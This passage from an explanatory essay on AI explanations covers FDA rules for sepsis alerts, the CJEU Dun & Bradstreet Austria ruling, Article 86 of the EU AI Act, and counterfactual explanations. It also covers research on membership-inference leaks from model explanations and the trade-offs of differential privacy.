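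Sepsis alerts don't qualify for the exemption, however good their explanations are. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that warns of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis is a device, partly because automation bias is more likely when people are short of time. In its January 2026 revision, the FDA became more lenient towards some software that offers a single recommendation, but it still regulates time-critical alerts.

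In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced that the FDA had cleared its sepsis alert, the first cleared alert that monitors patients continuously (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*). For this kind of clearance, known as 510(k), a company has to show that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market, but usually not that fewer patients die. Clearance also doesn't establish how well an alert will work with a particular hospital's patients and records, so a hospital that buys one still has good reason to run it silently first, as Duke did.

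## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

Nurses at Duke learned to trust Sepsis Watch by seeing its assessments of many patients. A person refused a loan or treatment because of a model's output sees only one result, so they can't judge the model by its track record. European law gives some of these people a right to an explanation, and a dispute in Vienna over a phone contract has settled part of what that explanation must contain.

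### The credit score behind the refusal

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by a company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them.

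The authority ordered the company to provide this information, and the company appealed, claiming a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court ruled for CK. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which the court considered not enough for her to understand her score. The company disclosed nothing more after the ruling, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went to court again.

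The second court saw signs that the company's account was false. The score it had sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert concluded that CK needed to know which of her data the company had used, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and which ranges of data received the same value. The expert also concluded that the company should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check this information.

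The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let her see which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a company's system doesn't excuse it from this duty. The CJEU suggested that, for a credit score, the Vienna court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

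The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. "Equal weighting" can't explain the refusal if it produced a very good score, even if it sounds plausible. If the Vienna court confirms that there were two different results, the company has to explain how it arrived at the one that counted against CK.

A short account in plain language is easier to contest than a formula but harder to check. An expert who had the formula could enter CK's data and see whether the refusal follows. The CJEU's ruling on trade secrets makes this check possible. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data has to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had denied access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU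 held that the GDPR doesn't allow this.

This gives the formula to someone who can test it, but the process is slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the first judgment in CK's favour, and it left the Vienna court to decide what the company must hand over.

### What Article 86 would add

The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In hospitals and welfare offices, a person usually makes the final decision, even if they mostly follow a score. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers more of these cases. It applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must, on request, give that person "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system"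 and of the main elements of the decision.

Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, compare the two rights. On a common reading of the GDPR, a decision was no longer automated once a person reviewed each case, even if automation bias led that person to accept the machine's answer. The CJEU narrowed this gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 still goes further, and covers any use of a system that is likely by its nature to influence the result substantially. (Wendehorst had proposed individual rights of this kind while the Act was being drafted, so she has some stake in a broad reading.)

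The systems covered include those that score credit, price health and life insurance, decide who is entitled to public health services, and sort emergency patients by urgency. A patient whose health authority refused her home care could therefore learn how much an AI assessment counted and the main reasons for the decision, though she couldn't demand the formula. A patient whose X-ray was misread by a diagnostic model would usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because it covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and AI in medical devices generally falls under a different list. The American rule on clinical software wouldn't help her either, because it concerns reasons that professionals can review.

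It is less clear when anyone can start using Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It didn't change the Act's general start date or amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed.

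The amended Act also exempts organisations using systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules start, unless the design later changes significantly. Public authorities using such systems have until August 2030 to comply. So applicants probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and someone refused by an old, unchanged credit model may not be able to even then. The consumer group BEUC warns in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* that people may deal with AI systems for several more years without the protections they had expected from August 2026. Until Article 86 applies, CK's right under the GDPR is more useful.

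### Whether institutions owe people reasons

The CJEU treats an explanation mainly as a means of contesting a decision. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a moral argument that doesn't depend on the law. People spend much of their lives under institutions that have power over them and that they can't easily leave, such as employers and welfare offices. To protect themselves there, they need what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within the institution.

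This requires knowing the rules and how they led to a decision. Someone who knows them can plan ahead, for instance by paying off a debt before applying for a loan, and can point out a mistake afterwards. Vredenburgh argues that this interest is important enough to give people a moral right to explanations.

One objection is that explanations protect this interest badly. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise to check them, and it took a long court case to reveal signs that CK's explanation was false. A regulator who tested a credit model on thousands of people could find its faults for everyone, including people who would never complain. The care programme that ranked patients by cost supports this objection because no patient could have found its bias from an explanation of her own score.

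But an applicant whose file contains somebody else's unpaid bill would notice the mistake immediately if the explanation mentioned the bill, while a regulator who looks at averages would miss it. The case for an individual right to an explanation is therefore strongest for mistakes about the individual, and much weaker for faults in the model as a whole.

### The smallest change that would reverse a decision

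Telling CK how different data would have changed her result would be a counterfactual explanation, an idea that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed for automated decisions in 2017. It describes a change in the inputs, usually the smallest, that would have led to a different decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender approves anyone who scores at least 520 on this formula:

score = 400 + 5 × income + 10 × years − 40 × missed payments

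Income is in hundreds of euros a month, and years is the number of years at the current address. An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has lived at her address for three years and has one missed payment on file. Her score is 400 + 100 + 30 − 40 = 490, so the lender refuses her.

To find the smallest change, the lender needs a way to compare euros with years. One method divides the change in each input, from x to x′, by s, a typical difference between applicants on that input:

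minimise Σ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / sⱼ, subject to score(x′) ≥ 520

If the typical differences are €500, four years and one missed payment, the possible changes to a single input are:

| Change | New score | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| €600 more income a month | 520 | 600 / 500 = 1.2 |
| Three more years at the address | 520 | 3 / 4 = 0.75 |
| No missed payment | 530 | 1 / 1 = 1 |

Combinations of these changes are larger than 0.75, so the counterfactual explanation is "you would have got the loan if you had lived at your address for six years". This matches the formula exactly but is of little use to her. If the missed payment is an error, she needs to see the third row so that she can have her file corrected. If it isn't, she may prefer to look for a better-paid job. A lender that sent only the smallest change would be telling the truth, but she wouldn't learn about the missed payment. It would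 do better to send several counterfactuals and the data it used.

A counterfactual also assumes that nothing else changes. Suppose the applicant moves to another city for a job that pays €600 more. She gains 30 points for the higher income but loses 30 for the years at her old address, so her score stays at 490. Even a change that raises her score may not make her more likely to repay, so applicants can game the scoring rule.

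Companies have some reason to worry that explanations will expose their trade secrets. Each counterfactual reveals a point at which the decision switches, so anyone who collected a few could work out the relative weights in this formula. Real models are harder to copy, but Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) report in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* that researchers have reconstructed models from both counterfactuals and gradients. Shokri and colleagues also investigated whether explanations reveal whose records were used to train the model.

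### Explanations that reveal who was in the data

An explanation can protect privacy by showing someone that a model uses information it shouldn't. CK might object if she learned that her date of birth or sex affected her credit score. That data is her own, but the expert's plan for checking her score would have required other people's scores too, so the Vienna court asked about their privacy. An explanation can also expose information about other people without mentioning them.

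Shokri and colleagues studied membership inference, an attack in which someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. This can be sensitive in itself. If a model was trained only on an HIV clinic's patients, learning that a person's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis. In the experiments, half of the records tested came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

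The researchers used six datasets, two of them medical. One contained 67,330 hospital stays in Texas, which the model used to predict the patient's main procedure. The other contained 101,766 records of diabetic patients, which the model used to predict readmission within 30 days. The remaining four datasets covered shoppers' purchases, census records and two collections of small photographs.

They first tested gradients, the measure of each input's effect that the simplest saliency maps show. If φᵢ is the gradient for input i, the attacker calculates how widely the gradients vary around their average:

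Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − average φ)²

The attacker guesses that the record was in the training data if this number is below a threshold. The attack can work because training pushes the model's decision boundary, where its answer switches, away from the training records. Small changes to one of those records then barely affect the prediction, so all the gradients are close to zero. Suppose one patient's four gradients are 0.01, −0.01, 0 and 0, which gives a variance of 0.0002, and another's are 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0, which gives 0.13. The first patient's record is more likely to have been in the training data. The attacker can choose the threshold by training similar models on similar data.

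The attack did better than guessing on the Texas hospital stays and the purchases, but failed on the diabetic patients, the census records and the photographs. The Texas model had largely memorised its data, with 98% accuracy on training records and 52% on new ones. The model for diabetic patients scored 64% on training records and 61% on new ones, which left the attacker little difference to detect. The photograph models had also memorised their data, but the attack failed on them because their gradients varied too much from one image to the next.

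The gradients also added little to what an attacker could learn from the model's predictions. Where the attack worked, the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers revealed membership too, and combining them with the gradients did no better than using the stronger of the two. Gradients are therefore most dangerous when a service hides its probabilities and shows only an answer and an explanation.

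Attacks on LIME, which tries out altered versions of a record, did no better than guessing. This is limited evidence that LIME is safe, because it is slow and the researchers tested it only on small models of the purchase and Texas data. The gradient attack also failed on the small purchase models. The researchers suspect that LIME leaks little because it queries the model on artificial records unlike any in the training data, which may also make its explanations less accurate.

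### Showing a patient other patients' records

The largest leak came from explanations that show the training records with the most influence on a prediction. The influence of a record x on the prediction for a person y is the difference its removal makes to the loss:

influence = loss for y without x in training − loss for y with x in training

A training record often strongly influences the model's prediction for that same record. An attacker can enter a patient's record, ask for an explanation and check whether the explanation includes that record. If it does, the record was certainly in the training data. Shokri and colleagues tested this on logistic regressions trained on 2,000 records each. The table gives the share of the diabetic patients' training records that were revealed this way, by the number of records each explanation showed.

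| Patients | Share of data | 1 record shown | 5 shown | 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Age 0–10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| White | 75% | 32% | 62% | 74% |
| African American | 19% | 36% | 66% | 78% |
| Hispanic | 2% | 40% | 61% | 77% |
| Asian American | 0.6% | 33% | 70% | 95% |

These are the same hospital records that had resisted the gradient attack. Young children were the most exposed, probably because a model can't learn much about them from other patients and so depends heavily on their own records. But 0.2% of 2,000 is about four children in each run, and the differences between the larger ethnic groups were small. Minorities weren't always more exposed. In the census data, with ten records shown, 19% of Black people's records were revealed, compared with 28% of white people's. People under 20 were hardly exposed, since almost none of them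 earned over $50,000 and the model could predict that from age alone.

An attacker can also use these explanations to collect records they don't already have. With one method, the researchers recovered 99.4% of a set of 1,800 dog and fish images, but only about 4% of the hospital records. They recovered more by then asking about each record they had found.

This is awkward for medicine because some researchers consider examples more promising than heat maps for clinicians. A hospital that shows doctors similar past cases could reduce the risk by using only cases from patients who have consented, but these might match the new patient less well.

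### What a privacy guarantee costs

Failed attacks don't prove that an explanation is safe, since a better attack might succeed. Differential privacy offers a guarantee against every attack of this kind. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A method M for producing explanations satisfies the guarantee if, for any set S of possible explanations,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

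A small ε means the explanation would have been almost as likely without that person. If an attacker starts with a 50% chance of being right about membership, an explanation can raise this to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is about 52.5% when ε is 0.1. The values of ε add up with repeated use, so after ten such explanations the limit is about 73%.

To meet the guarantee, a method usually adds random noise. Suppose an explanation reports the average effect of a drug on the risk scores of n patients, and each patient's effect lies between −1 and 1. Replacing one patient can change the average by up to 2/n, and a standard method adds noise with an average size of 2/(nε). If ε is 0.1, the average noise is 0.002 for 10,000 patients, which hardly matters, but 0.5 for 40 patients. If the drug actually raises the score by 0.2 on average, an explanation based on 40 patients could easily report that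 it lowers the score.

Shokri and colleagues wrote that none of the explanation tools then available had a provable privacy guarantee. Shokri and Zick later developed a method with Neel Patel, described in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2022). It adds noise while building each explanation and reuses earlier explanations where it can, so each new one uses less of the total ε. This reduces the loss of quality but can't eliminate it.

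People from small groups are likely to be harmed most. Shokri and colleagues warned that minorities may have to choose between a greater risk of exposure and worse explanations, and in the drug example the 40 patients get a nearly useless explanation. A hospital could give the exact figures to an auditor bound to secrecy, much as the CJEU lets a court examine a company's formula. That would help to find faults in the model, but the patients would still have only the noisy version to use in a dispute.
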